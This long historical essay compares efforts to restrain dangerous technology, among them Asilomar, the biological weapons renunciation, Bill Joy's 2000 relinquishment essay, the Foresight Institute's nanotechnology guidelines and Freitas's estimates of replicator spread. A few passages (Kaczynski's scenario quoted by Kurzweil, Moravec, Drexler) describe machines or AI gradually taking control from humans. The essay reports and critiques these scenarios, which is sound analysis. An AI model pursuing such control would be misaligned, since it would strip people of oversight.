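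These two differences matter a good deal. In 1975 those calling for caution were among the most respected people in the field, and the work they wanted to postpone was happening in their own laboratories. Grace wrote in 2015, when AI researchers seldom led efforts to reduce the risks of AI and many people thought the danger was decades away. More of those researchers have since spoken out, and AI systems have become much more powerful, so the situation in AI is now closer to that of 1975 than it was when she compared them.

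Grace was cautious about whether the Asilomar conference had succeeded. The organisers achieved their short-term aims, but the danger turned out to be close to non-existent, so the precautions were never really tested. She asked how they would have done against a real danger. Containment that works well for moderate harms may be nearly useless against an extreme one. Suppose an organism escapes about once a month, and better procedures halve the chance of an outbreak. If the organism causes a brief stomach ache, the procedures halve the problem, but if it destroys civilisation, they delay the catastrophe by only about a month.

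It is also uncertain whether the biologists would have stopped altogether if the risks had looked worse. They did rule out a few experiments, and they had kept to the moratorium. But a sizeable minority thought nobody should ever constrain science, and nearly everyone had a career at stake. Berg, Watson and Singer noticed that scientists tended to think their own experiments were safe but agreed that other people's might not be. Pollack, who had made the original telephone call, thought he would probably have explained away his worries if his own work had been affected.

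Asilomar is a single case, and Grace acknowledged that she had picked the steps she studied after the fact for being important, so they could be expected to have had their intended short-term effects. The case is decent evidence that scientists can keep to a voluntary pause of a few months on experiments they want to do. It is much weaker evidence about whether they could give up a field for good, which nobody at Asilomar tried to do.

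### The cases side by side

| Case | Who acted | What stopped | For how long | How it was checked | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American renunciation, 1969 | President Nixon | American biological weapons, and toxins from 1970 | No end date | Journalists watched the disposal, and Soviet officials visited former laboratories | The United States destroyed its stocks, but Soviet officials professed doubt |
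| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Governments | Development, production and possession of biological weapons, but not research | No end date | No inspection system | The Soviet Union broke it in secret from 1975 until at least 1992 |
| Recombinant DNA moratorium, 1974 | Berg's committee, then biologists worldwide | Two kinds of experiment | About seven months | No formal checks, only the opinion of colleagues | Scientists kept to it |
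| Asilomar and the NIH guidelines, 1975 and 1976 | Biologists, then their main American funder | A few of the most dangerous experiments, while the rest went ahead under containment | Until evidence allowed the NIH to relax the rules | A condition of NIH grants, voluntary for companies | Research grew quickly, and the feared accidents did not happen |

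## What Bill Joy argued in 2000

Matthew Meselson argued in the 1960s that a country with nuclear weapons endangers itself by developing cheaper ways to destroy cities. Thirty years later, in *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000) applied much the same reasoning to technologies that were not weapons. He cited a talk Meselson had given the year before, and his main reason for hope was the American renunciation of biological weapons.

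Joy argued that the products of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics could copy themselves, that knowledge alone would be enough to misuse them, and that companies were racing to develop them for profit. He thought people could not solve the problem by leaving the Earth, and that defences would come too late or be as dangerous as the things they were meant to stop. He therefore called relinquishment the only realistic alternative he could see.

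### How Joy came to worry

Joy dated his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar after both had spoken at a conference. Kurzweil told John Searle, a philosopher who studies consciousness, that people would become robots or fuse with them. Searle thought this was impossible because robots could not be conscious. Joy had always regarded such ideas as science fiction, but he took the prediction seriously because he respected Kurzweil's record as an inventor.

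Kurzweil gave Joy part of a forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. One passage described how people might lose control to machines without any revolt. They would hand over more and more decisions because the machines made better ones, until the decisions were too complex for people to make and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. If a small elite kept control instead, it would no longer need other people's labour and might decide to get rid of them. Kurzweil revealed on the next page that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy thought Kaczynski criminally insane, but he saw some merit in the passage and began showing it to friends to see how they reacted.

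### Self-replication and gray goo

Joy was most afraid of technologies that could copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which goes off only once, they could keep multiplying after a single mistake or malicious act, without further effort from anyone. He had spent 25 years working on computer networks, where something that copies itself can disable a machine or bring down a service. He argued that uncontrolled copying in the physical world could do far worse damage.

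This premise is easiest to accept for genetics, since living things already copy themselves. Joy worried that genetic engineering would let someone create a "White Plague", deliberately or by accident. He took the name from a Frank Herbert novel in which a molecular biologist goes insane after his family is murdered and releases a contagious disease that kills selectively.

Nanotechnology is engineering at the scale of a nanometre, a billionth of a metre. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, which Joy had read in the 1980s, proposed molecular machines called assemblers that would build products atom by atom. Drexler thought they could make almost anything for no more than the cost of wood. One assembler would be too small to make much by itself, so the scheme relies on assemblers that can also copy themselves. If an assembler and all its copies each made one copy an hour, there would be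 more than a trillion after 40 hours, provided they did not run out of material or energy.

Drexler himself warned that artificial "bacteria" able to consume almost anything might outcompete real ones, spread on the wind like pollen, and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. People in the field called this the gray goo problem. The replicators would not have to be gray or gooey, but the name was a reminder that something could wipe out all other life and still be less interesting than crabgrass. Joy thought a simple laboratory accident could start such a disaster. He also thought people might release destructive devices on purpose, since they could design them to attack only one region or only people with certain genes.

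For most of the 1990s Joy had not expected any of this soon, because physicists had persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work. In the summer of 1999 the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics, which uses single molecules as parts of circuits, was now practical. Joy concluded that assemblers were quite likely within 20 years. This went well beyond the evidence, because molecular circuits cannot build copies of themselves. Freeman Dyson, a physicist who debated Joy in 2001, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 2003 that nothing remotely like an assembler had emerged, and that the most useful products of nanotechnology so far were computer chips, which cannot copy themselves. Engineered germs alone would have supported Joy's premise about replication, but they would not have justified limits on nanotechnology or robotics.

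### Intelligent robots by 2030

Joy based his claim about robots on the speed of computers. Moore's law, the observation that the power of computer chips grows exponentially, had held for decades. Joy had helped design three kinds of microprocessor, and until 1999 he expected this growth to meet physical limits in about 2010. He now thought that molecular electronics would keep it going for another 30 years. By 2030 manufacturers would probably be able to mass-produce machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. (Doubling every 18 months for 30 years gives 20 doublings, or about a million.)

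Joy wrote that this much computing power seemed to make an intelligent robot possible by 2030, and that from there it would be a small step to a robot species that made evolved copies of itself. He did not say either would exist by then.

Joy took his account of what might follow largely from Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon. Moravec observed that species almost never survive an encounter with superior competitors, citing South America's marsupials, most of which died out after northern mammals arrived. He argued that in a completely free market, robotic industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until humans could not afford to live. He thought that governments could tax the robots' output and support people in comfort, perhaps for a long while. Joy was also unimpressed by the hope that people might survive by moving their minds into machines, because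 he doubted that the result would be human. He asked his friend Danny Hillis, a computer designer, about humans merging with robots, and Hillis said that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them.

Joy did not explain how computing power would turn into intelligence. Davies objected in *Letters to the Editor*, a reply printed in *Wired*, that much of the most advanced AI research did not even need the full power of existing computers, and that the bottleneck was understanding intelligence. Joy admitted that he had never felt he was designing an intelligent machine, because hardware and software were so fragile. He inferred that the future would probably turn out worse than the enthusiasts imagined, since engineers overestimate their ability to design things. In 2000, that fragility was also a reason to expect intelligent robots later than 2030.

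### Knowledge and commerce

Building a nuclear weapon in the twentieth century required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons usually required large programmes. Joy expected genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) to require none of these. He warned of "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" that individuals or small groups could carry out without large facilities. In *Killjoy*, an April 2000 interview with Salon, he predicted that within 20 or 30 years people with much faster personal computers would be able to manufacture whatever they could design, including new diseases. Joy (2000) allowed 50 years for this in *Gare aux robots cinglés*, an article for the French newspaper *Libération*, and said it would be as easy as printing a page on a laser printer.

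In Walker's *An Interview with Bill Joy*, Joy conceded that genetics still required laboratory experiments, but he thought this barrier would shrink and eventually disappear as biology became more computational. He gave little reason to expect that making a germ would become as easy as designing one on a computer, unless assemblers could turn designs directly into objects. His claim that knowledge alone would be enough therefore depends partly on his doubtful forecast about nanotechnology.

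Governments had developed nuclear, biological and chemical weapons mostly in their own laboratories, but companies were developing the GNR technologies (genetics, nanotechnology and robotics). Joy thought competition drove these companies forward while nobody could profit from publicising the dangers. He guessed in *Libération* that the new sciences might create a million billion dollars of wealth.

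Joy was inconsistent about what he feared most. He told Salon that commercial companies did not worry him and that he wanted to keep these technologies away from crazy people, but he told Walker that he was less concerned about a James Bond megalomaniac than about a normal business venture with a disastrous result that nobody had foreseen. A government could try to stop a lone attacker by restricting who may have the technology, but this would not prevent an accident at a company allowed to have it.

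### Escape and defence

Joy cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more, and Kurzweil, who thought humanity had a better than even chance of surviving. Joy found neither estimate encouraging, especially since they left out disasters that would kill only part of humanity.

Some people had suggested colonising the galaxy with probes that copied themselves as they travelled from star to star. Joy asked who would be responsible for the people left behind, most of humanity, and suspected that the colonists would take their problems with them. He did not point out that the plan also needs self-replicating machines, the main thing he wanted to escape.

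Joy gave more attention to defence. In the 1980s the Reagan administration had proposed a shield against Soviet missiles, and Joy quoted the writer Arthur C. Clarke, who thought a complete national shield was nonsense. Drexler had proposed nanomachines that would act as a sort of immune system for the biosphere by attacking dangerous replicators. Joy replied that this system might develop an autoimmune disorder and attack the biosphere itself. He thought shields against engineered germs and robots would face similar difficulties, and that their side effects would be at least as dangerous as the threats they guarded against. In his interview with Walker he added that defence has to be perfect, because it must stop every virus, including unknown ones, while an attacker needs only one that gets through.

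The objection to Drexler's shield is reasonable, but Joy gave no comparable argument about genetics or robotics. A defence also does not always have to be perfect. A vaccine that prevents most cases of a disease is well worth having. Requiring a perfect defence makes sense only for something like gray goo, where no recovery would be possible after a single failure.

An argument by elimination also has to consider all the options, and Joy barely considered letting research continue under safety rules. He came closest in a note citing David Forrest, who had written about regulating nanotechnology. Forrest reasoned that if developers had to pay for any harm they caused, none could cover the cost of destroying the biosphere, so in theory nobody should develop nanotechnology. Joy concluded that this left only government regulation, called that "not a comforting thought", and did not discuss it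 further.

### The precedents in the essay

Joy used the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, to show how hard it is to stop a project once it is under way. The physicists began because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first, but they continued after Germany surrendered. When some of them suggested stopping, Robert Oppenheimer argued that the soon-to-be-founded United Nations should know about atomic weapons from the start. Joy found this reason strange and thought it more likely that the project continued out of momentum, since the first test was so close. The physicists went ahead with that test after an early calculation had suggested that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and a later one had put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million.

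Joy thought there might be even less warning this time than there had been with the atomic bomb. The last step in building the bomb had been large and difficult, but a breakthrough to uncontrolled self-replication could come as suddenly as the news that scientists had cloned a mammal.

Joy discussed the Baruch Plan in one paragraph of the essay. He described the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which preceded the plan, as a form of relinquishment in which nations would have given up nuclear weapons work to an international agency. To explain why the plan failed, he quoted the historian Richard Rhodes, who suggested that Baruch had doomed it by insisting on "conventional sanctions" but thought that Stalin's government would almost certainly have rejected it anyway. Joy concluded that the opportunity to avoid the arms race was lost very quickly. That opportunity was probably small, since it seems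 likely that Stalin would have refused any version of the plan.

Joy drew hope from the American decision to abandon biological weapons unilaterally and without preconditions, which he called a "shining example" of relinquishment. He wrote that the United States realised these weapons would take an enormous effort to create but that others could then copy them easily, so they might reach rogue nations or terrorists. This was Meselson's reason rather than the one Nixon announced. Joy added that the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention embodied the relinquishment of both kinds of weapon.

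Joy did not mention that the Soviet Union had secretly violated the 1972 convention, though this was public knowledge by 2000. The violation makes the American decision poor evidence that others will follow an example, which matters a great deal if one person with a computer can cause a catastrophe. Nixon had also given up something his government hardly valued, whereas Joy wanted people to give up part of something he thought might be worth a million billion dollars.

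Joy hoped to extend the example to nuclear weapons. He conceded this would be politically difficult, because the US Senate had recently rejected a treaty banning nuclear tests. But he thought abolishing nuclear weapons could help build a habit of relinquishing dangerous technologies. He also thought cutting the world's stock to 100 weapons would be enough to remove the threat of extinction they posed.

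Joy mentioned neither Asilomar nor the moratorium on recombinant DNA in the essay. He also did not mention them in *Libération*, in his interviews with Salon and Walker, or in *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (2000), the text of an October 1999 talk that he expanded into the essay. In an article for *The Washington Post*, he listed some first steps that he said were suggested by the history of weapons of mass destruction. By October 2000, Joy was giving talks or publishing articles on the subject at least once a week, according to Dixon (2000) in *Manifest Technology*. He may therefore have mentioned Asilomar somewhere, but no such mention between 2000 and 2006 has been found.

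Joy's omission of Asilomar is a little odd, because the biologists of 1974 were worried about organisms that could copy themselves, and for a few months they gave up the research they thought dangerous, as Joy wanted scientists to do. Dyson brought up their moratorium when he debated Joy at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2001, and complained that Joy ignored biologists' long record of regulating dangerous work. Perhaps Joy was thinking about weapons, since his model for how scientists might discuss GNR was the Pugwash Conferences, which had dealt with arms control since 1957. Asilomar would also have suited his opponents better, since most of the research went ahead afterward.

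### How GNR differs from nuclear technology

Joy himself pointed out the main weaknesses of the nuclear comparison. He wrote that the situation in 1945 had been simpler because nuclear technology divided reasonably well into military and commercial uses, and other countries could detect atomic tests and measure radioactivity.

Joy made 1945 sound simpler than it was. The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants had found peaceful and military work hard to separate, and detecting a test shows only that a country already has a bomb. But he was right that GNR would be harder to control. The consultants could build their plan around uranium, which has to be mined and refined, while Joy recognised that people can copy ideas freely.

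When Salon asked Joy who should control the technologies, he replied that they differed from nuclear technology in at least seven ways, each of which made them harder to regulate.

| Difference | Joy's explanation |
|---|---|
| Speed | Computing power grows so fast that things people think impossible are already on their way |
| Amplification | Self-replication lets one person cause very wide effects, as in the attacks that disrupted the Web in February 2000 |
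| Irreversibility | Life on Earth would survive a nuclear war, but nobody could call back something deadly released into the environment |
| Commercial value | Businesses rather than armies develop these technologies and expect to make a great deal of money from them |
| Wide access | Designing something takes only a personal computer, while few people could have a plant for refining uranium or plutonium |
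| A blurred line between machines and life | Nanotechnology would produce machines that reproduce, and genetic engineers have to understand cells as mechanisms |
| Unpredictability | Progress on so many fronts brings surprises, such as Dolly the cloned sheep |

Of these differences, wide access does the most to make international control impractical, because the Acheson-Lilienthal plan depended on a scarce material and these technologies do not require one. Because they have commercial value, far more people would lose by relinquishment and would resist it. Amplification and irreversibility strengthen the case for control but make it harder to achieve, since a system that caught nine out of ten violators might work against bombs but not against replicators. Joy did not explain how the blurred line between machines and life would hinder regulation, though it could leave governments unsure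 which rules applied.

### Verification, an oath and personal refusal

Joy thought that verification would be difficult but possible. He reasoned that it gets harder the more forbidden work resembles legitimate work. In genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, the two are often the same until a late stage, so he wanted a verification system like the one for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale and covering computer networks as well as physical sites. He expected strong resistance, because companies would have to reveal some of what they normally keep secret and individuals would lose some privacy and freedom.

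To make this openness more acceptable, he suggested new ways of protecting intellectual property. He told Salon that a company studying a dangerous virus to find a cure, for example, might hold an unpublished patent. He immediately doubted the idea because he could not see how anyone would enforce a secret patent, and he said it sounded like Kafka.

However, biological weapons had no verification system that Joy could use as a model. Governments were still negotiating one when he wrote, and the talks failed the next year. The Chemical Weapons Convention had inspectors, but they checked chemicals and factories rather than knowledge.

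Joy therefore relied heavily on scientists and engineers, who he thought should adopt a code like the Hippocratic oath and report violations even at great personal sacrifice. He quoted an appeal by Hans Bethe, a Manhattan Project physicist, for scientists to stop all work on nuclear weapons and other weapons of potential mass destruction. This advice is clearer for someone designing a warhead than for a biologist whose results might lead to either a vaccine or a plague. When Joy repeated his proposal at a conference in Camden, Maine, The Christian Science Monitor's *'Do no harm,' scientists are told* noted that a London group, the Institute for Social Invention, had already proposed such an oath.

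Joy did set an example. Jackson reported in *Sun's Bill Joy doubts good things will come in small packages* that Joy told an audience at the National Science Foundation in May 2000 that he would not work on nanotechnology. President Clinton had proposed spending $274 million on it in the next fiscal year. Joy preferred to make computer systems more reliable, which he thought would help defenders more than attackers. Every homeowner needs a working burglar alarm, for example, while a burglar can look for the one house where the alarm is broken.

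Joy probably gave up little by refusing, since he was not a nanotechnologist. Computing was a harder case, because he had spent years designing microprocessors and his argument about robots depended on computers getting ever faster. He told Salon that he had little control over the speed of personal computers, and that he had sent his article to Andy Grove and Gordon Moore of the chip maker Intel. In the essay he wrote that he would be morally obliged to stop working on software if he came to believe that it made the world more dangerous, and that he could imagine such a day coming.

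### What Joy left open

In the essay, Joy did not specify which technologies people should give up. He wrote of technologies that are "too dangerous" and of certain kinds of knowledge, and thought humanity might understand what to relinquish once it had agreed on what it wanted. A reader could take him to mean only self-replicating assemblers or all of nanotechnology, which would be a much larger sacrifice.

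He also did not say who should go first, or whether the United States should give up any part of GNR alone, as it had done with biological weapons, even though he feared an arms race in these technologies. He repeated Rhodes's criticism of Baruch for adding sanctions and proposed none of his own, so it is unclear what would have happened to a company or government that the inspectors caught. In an interview just before the essay came out, he doubted that anyone could rein in these advances in the commercial world (Markoff 2000).

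Joy gradually became more specific over the following months. According to Castillo's *Chief Sun Scientist Worries About Technology's Effects*, he did not propose a body to oversee technology when he spoke at Harvard in May. But he said the country might need clearer laws, and perhaps a constitutional amendment, to distinguish speech from weapons once computer code could be a weapon. He went further in his newspaper articles.

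| Article | What to give up | Who would act | Means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wired*, April 2000 | Technologies and knowledge that are too dangerous, with no list | Scientists and engineers, and inspectors from an unnamed body | Verification, an oath and whistleblowing, with no penalties |
| *The Washington Post*, as Dyson quoted it | Knowledge and technologies so dangerous that nobody should ever have them | An international body to examine dangers in public, and international control of things too dangerous to sell | An oath, legal liability and insurance |
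| *Libération*, August 2000 | "Unlimited" nanotechnology | Scientists, companies and the public, with international control of laboratories doing extremely dangerous work | A ban, an oath and costly compulsory insurance |

Joy was clearest in the article in *Libération*, where he wanted experiments on the genes of smallpox and other deadly diseases confined to secure laboratories under international control, even when companies ran them. This is closer to containment than to relinquishment, and similar to what the biologists at Asilomar had recommended. He wanted an outright ban only for technologies such as unlimited nanotechnology, and wrote that some leading nanotechnologists agreed.

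Under compulsory insurance, insurers would charge more for riskier methods, giving companies a reason to choose safer ones. This might work for a laboratory accident that killed a few people, but no insurer could pay for the destruction of the biosphere. A premium that reflected that risk would therefore amount to a ban, as Forrest's argument implied.

At Davos in 2001, Joy urged scientists to renounce research that could lead to a clear danger of extinction, and said the public should at least get to vote on whether it continued. A newspaper column quoted in Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy at World Economic Forum* dismissed a vote as impractical because voters knew too little and the technologies were changing too fast for them to learn. By 2006, Joy was placing more emphasis on restricting access. Huang (2006), in *How much do we need to know?*, summarized his message as limiting access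 to information and technologies that could give malicious individuals unprecedented power.

### Early reactions

People listened to Joy because of his position in the computer industry. Markoff noted that such warnings had usually come from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream. Peter Trei recommended the essay on a mailing list two days after it went on sale, and wrote that Joy was no nut and had "reputation capital to burn" (*Bill Joy suggests limits to freedom and research*, 2000). Sid Karin, the director of a supercomputing organisation, was still remarking on the buzz about the essay in July (Karin, 2000).

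Other technologists were less impressed. Nathan Myhrvold, the chief technology officer of Microsoft, told Markoff that people had always made apocalyptic predictions about technology, usually by claiming that the next generation was really different. This fairly describes Joy's seven differences and is a good reason to ask for evidence, but past false alarms do not show that self-replicating machines or engineered plagues are harmless. John Seely Brown of Xerox and Paul Duguid of the University of California, Berkeley, thought that Joy saw the approaching technologies clearly but saw no way to control them (Brown and Duguid, 2000). Reason's *Joy, to the World* called the essay a childish manifesto.

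Joy appeared with Moravec and others at Stanford University before a crowd of about 1,000. Salon reported that the audience liked his call for limits but his fellow scientists were unconvinced. *Wired*'s own news service reported that Silicon Valley was paying little attention. Joy had sent the essay to a few hundred senior people at Sun and received about 25 replies, all supportive. He acknowledged that others might have disagreed and kept quiet, though he thought this unlikely at Sun. He told Salon he had most wanted someone to stand up and tell him he was totally wrong, but nobody had eased his fears.

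*Wired* printed about ten pages of replies from 85 readers in its July issue. *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), a post on a mailing list whose members had already attacked the essay, expressed disappointment that most of the replies were favourable. The magazine's editors presumably chose which letters to print, and many of the writers applauded Joy for raising the subject, which doesn't mean they supported relinquishment. The novelist Bruce Sterling, for example, was glad to see a leading technologist have his moral crisis in public and before the damage was done.

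Two of the letters dealt with relinquishment itself. Kurzweil wrote that he and Joy disagreed only about its "granularity". He thought that abandoning whole fields would drive them underground, and favoured fine-grained relinquishment, in which researchers give up specific dangerous designs or practices but continue work in the field. Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer, liked the idea of granularity but was wary of any relinquishment that needed "nonrelinquished enforcement". If detecting secret nanotechnology required advanced nanotechnology, for instance, the inspectors would have to keep and improve what everyone else had given up. The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants had accepted such an arrangement in 1946, when they proposed that their Authority alone should do research on atomic explosives.

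## The Foresight Institute's rules for nanotechnology

In *Engines of Creation*, published 14 years before Joy's essay, Eric Drexler (1986) considered whether people should give up nanotechnology and concluded that they couldn't. He wanted them to steer the technology and build defences against it instead. That year he founded the Foresight Institute, an educational nonprofit in Palo Alto, California. In June 2000, two months after Joy's essay, the institute published safety rules for nanotechnology, citing as a precedent the gene-splicing rules that had followed the Asilomar conference.

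### Drexler's case against halting research

Drexler treated nanotechnology and AI together and considered how people might stop them. A researcher could refuse to do the work, but others would carry on. A popular movement could stop research only where the people held power, so even at its most successful, it would let a more repressive state take the lead. He allowed that unilateral nuclear disarmament made some sense, because nuclear weapons can destroy a country but cannot occupy or govern it. But a state with assemblers or advanced AI could seize and rule a country no matter how its people resisted.

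He found a verifiable worldwide ban more promising but saw two obstacles. First, research has no natural place to stop, because biochemistry leads to nanotechnology, and computing to AI, in small steps that each bring medical, military or economic benefits. Negotiators can define nuclear technology, and in principle ban it, because it needs certain isotopes of rare metals. Second, inspectors can limit a secret nuclear force because reactors and weapons are fairly large, but dangerous replicators would be microscopic and AI software intangible. Enforcing a ban by conquest would mean occupying countries with nuclear weapons, then trusting the conqueror to suppress its own research and watch the whole world forever.

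The argument about inspection is weaker than it looks. In the same chapter, Drexler rejected a secret Western crash programme because it would involve too many people for too many years to stay secret. If so, a rival's programme might also be hard to hide, at least in its early decades. A dictatorship can keep secrets better than a democracy, as the Soviet biological weapons programme showed, but even that programme needed dozens of facilities.

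Drexler's alternative was for the democracies to keep a large enough lead that they had time to be careful. They would confine early assemblers to sealed laboratories, keep some details secret, and use the time to build "active shields", automated systems that protect without threatening anyone. A shield in orbit, for example, might fire only at a mass launch of missiles, whoever launched them. The nanomachine immune system that Joy criticised was another. Drexler thought automated engineering might be a million times faster than human engineering, so a year's lead would amount to a million years of human design work.

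Drexler wanted activists to press for "selective, intelligently targeted delay" that would postpone threats until defences were ready, which is close to what people later called differential technological development. The plan would require great restraint from whoever was in the lead. Drexler expected a concentration of power greater than any in history and wanted institutions with checks and balances to manage it, but he could not say how anyone would make the leader accept them.

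### The Monterey workshop

In February 1999 Foresight and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, a research foundation in Palo Alto, held a weekend workshop in Monterey, a few miles from Asilomar. The twelve participants, far fewer than at Asilomar, included Drexler, the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, the law professor Glenn Reynolds and Neil Jacobstein, who chaired the foundation. They agreed on draft guidelines and were still debating whether these were ready for wide publication when Joy's essay came out.

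Joy helped with the final draft. According to the Foresight Institute's background notes to the guidelines, he joined a discussion of them in May 2000 and made several constructive suggestions, including a requirement that developers carry insurance. He proposed compulsory insurance again in *Libération* that August.

The Foresight Institute's announcement, *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000), estimated that the full technology was still decades away. Merkle said there that the safest approach was to develop nanotechnology in democratic countries under public oversight, partly to pre-empt secret development by undemocratic regimes. Drexler had made much the same argument during the Cold War.

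### How the safeguards would work

The central rule was that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Most of the other design rules were ways to ensure this.

One rule was to make a device depend completely on a single artificial fuel, or on a "vitamin" that does not exist in nature. An assembler in a factory would get the substance from its operators. If it escaped, it could copy itself only until its supply ran out. The Asilomar organisers had relied on a similar idea when they called for bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory.

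Merkle's broadcast architecture would withhold instructions instead of materials. A bacterium can reproduce wherever it finds food because it carries its own genes, but a broadcast assembler would carry no plan of itself and would build only by following transmitted instructions, step by step. It would do nothing out of range, and the operators could stop every assembler at once by switching off the transmitter. *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006), a later version of the rules, specified that the transmitted instructions should be encrypted, presumably so that outsiders could not easily control the machines.

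Some replicators might still carry their own blueprints, and the guidelines were meant to keep these from evolving. When a living cell makes one mistake in copying its genes, the rest usually still work, so the mutant may survive and occasionally does better than its parent. The guidelines required developers to encrypt blueprints so that even one wrong digit in a copy would turn the whole plan into nonsense when decoded. The faulty copy could build nothing, so natural selection would have no slightly altered machines to work on.

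The Foresight Institute also suggested giving devices termination dates, making replicating systems keep audit trails, and routing control signals through the whole device so that a broken-off part could not work alone. Engineers could combine safeguards. For example, an escaped assembler that needed both a broadcast signal and an artificial vitamin would be harmless unless both safeguards failed, although one design mistake might defeat both.

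An inspector with the plans of a machine could check most of these features, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about AI safety, later remarked that such rules are easier to check than an AI's goals. But the features only protect against accidents, because someone who wants a replicator that can live in the wild will leave them out.

### The debt to recombinant DNA

The Foresight guidelines cite the result of Asilomar, the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA, as self-regulation by biologists, but never mention Asilomar by name. The drafters wrote that the NIH rules "illustrate that advance preparations are possible and can be effective". They conceded that molecular machines would differ from organisms as much as a 747 differs from a sparrow. They were impressed that privately funded researchers had kept submitting their plans for review when they did not have to. By 2006 Jacobstein had put this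 passage under the heading "Successful Precedent".

So Foresight accepted the gene-splicing model, which Joy's essay had left out, and objected only to a ban on the whole field. But Foresight's guidelines contained no moratorium, whereas biologists had stopped some experiments before they wrote their rules. The omission mattered little in 2000 because nobody had an assembler.

The difference in enforcement was more serious. The NIH could withhold grants, whereas Foresight had no comparable power over anyone. In the Foresight Institute announcement, Jim Von Ehr, the head of Zyvex, an early nanotechnology company, proposed that funding agencies, even military ones, require a pledge to follow the guidelines before paying for advanced work. This requirement would have supplied much of what made the NIH system effective.

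The drafters also wrote that the NIH rules "did achieve their intended effect". The evidence for this is weak because, as Grace pointed out, the rules were never tested against a serious danger. The precedent therefore could not show whether such rules would contain a machine able to consume the biosphere.

### Foresight's replies to Joy

In an interview that the Foresight Institute reprinted in part, Merkle said that relinquishment was not effective at all unless it was 100 percent effective. If it were 99.99 percent effective, the 0.01 percent who ignored such calls would develop the technology. The guidelines made the same point about treaties, and added that a treaty might put only the United States and other rule-following countries at a disadvantage. The participants acknowledged reasonable arguments on both sides and did not endorse a treaty.

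This argument assumes that the 0.01 percent could succeed alone. If assemblers need decades of work by thousands of scientists, a ban that stopped nearly all of that work would delay assemblers for a long time, and Drexler had thought delay worthwhile. The argument also applies to Foresight's own rules, because even if 99.99 percent of developers built in the safeguards, the rest could still build a replicator without them. Foresight could answer that the responsible majority would by then have its own nanotechnology to defend itself with. Its case against relinquishment therefore depends on defence working, which Joy doubted.

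In an article excerpted by the Foresight Institute, Reynolds and a co-author wrote that nanotechnology research, like cruder research on biological and chemical warfare, could be done secretly, on small budgets and in places that are hard to find. They cited biological warfare, Joy's favourite precedent, as evidence that a popular agreement to abandon a technology does not necessarily have good consequences. The Soviet violation supports their point about secrecy but not the one about small budgets, since the Soviet programme was enormous.

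Foresight's staff mostly sided with Joy's critics. *Working quantum dots*, the Foresight Institute's page of short news items, praised Virginia Postrel's rebuttal in *Reason* as concise and eloquent, and said it would unfortunately get less than a tenth of the coverage Joy had. Another item noted that Joy, in *Nature*, had called Drexler "naive" about the dangers of nanotechnology.

In practice, the positions of Joy and the Foresight Institute were fairly close. That autumn, Foresight passed on a report that Joy had denied wanting to ban any research and had said he was only calling for a return to common sense. This is hard to reconcile with his call in *Libération* a few months earlier for a ban on "unlimited" nanotechnology. But Foresight also wanted nobody to build replicators that could live in the wild, and it wanted insurers to reward safe developers. The two sides still disagreed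 mainly about whether anyone could trust developers to regulate themselves.

### Freitas on runaway replicators

Neither Drexler nor Joy had worked out how fast gray goo could spread. Robert Freitas, a research scientist at Zyvex, made the first serious attempt in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000). He used "ecophagy" to mean eating the environment. He thought that machines able to do this would take long, deliberate effort to design and were highly unlikely to arise by accident alone.

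He began with the worst case. The smallest plausible replicator would have about 70 million atoms, weigh 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg and need about 100 seconds to copy itself, while the fastest bacteria need 15 to 20 minutes. All the carbon in living things would make about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg of replicators. If their total mass grows exponentially, the time needed is

t = τ ln(M/m),

where τ is the copying time, m the starting mass and M the final mass. M/m is about 7 × 10³², whose natural logarithm is about 76, so the replicators would consume all life on Earth in 7,600 seconds, a little over two hours. This assumes that every part starts work as soon as it is finished. If each machine has to be complete first, the total doubles every 100 seconds and the process takes about three hours.

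Freitas then considered what would slow the replicators down. If released in one place and carried by the wind, they would need more than three weeks to get round the world, although an attacker could avoid this delay by releasing them in many places at once. A shortage of some element would also slow them. The designs of the time used a much higher proportion of sulphur than living things and rocks contain, so collecting it might make copying up to 41 times slower.

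The most important limit was heat. Rearranging molecules wastes energy, about 100 megajoules for each kilogram of product in the designs engineers could then foresee. Replicators that consumed the biosphere in hours would overheat the biomass they fed on. Freitas calculated that replicators would need about 20 months to consume it if they worked slowly enough to warm the Earth by only about 4°C, roughly the warming he thought climate monitoring would detect immediately. Faster replicators would be hotter and easier to detect.

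He also considered replicators that grew on something other than living things before they harmed them.

| Scenario | What the replicators live on | How fast they spread | What might give them away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecophagy on land | Living things | About 20 months with 4°C of warming | Heat visible to satellites |
| "Gray plankton" | Carbon compounds in and under the sea | No overall time given | Warming of 1°C near the seabed, once there are about 20,000 tonnes of them |
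| "Gray dust" | Gases in the air, and sunlight | About two days to darken the sky | A 1 percent loss of sunlight, or dust monitors much earlier |
| "Gray lichens" | Rock, and sunlight | At least 2.6 years to equal the mass of life on land | Regular sampling of soil and rock |

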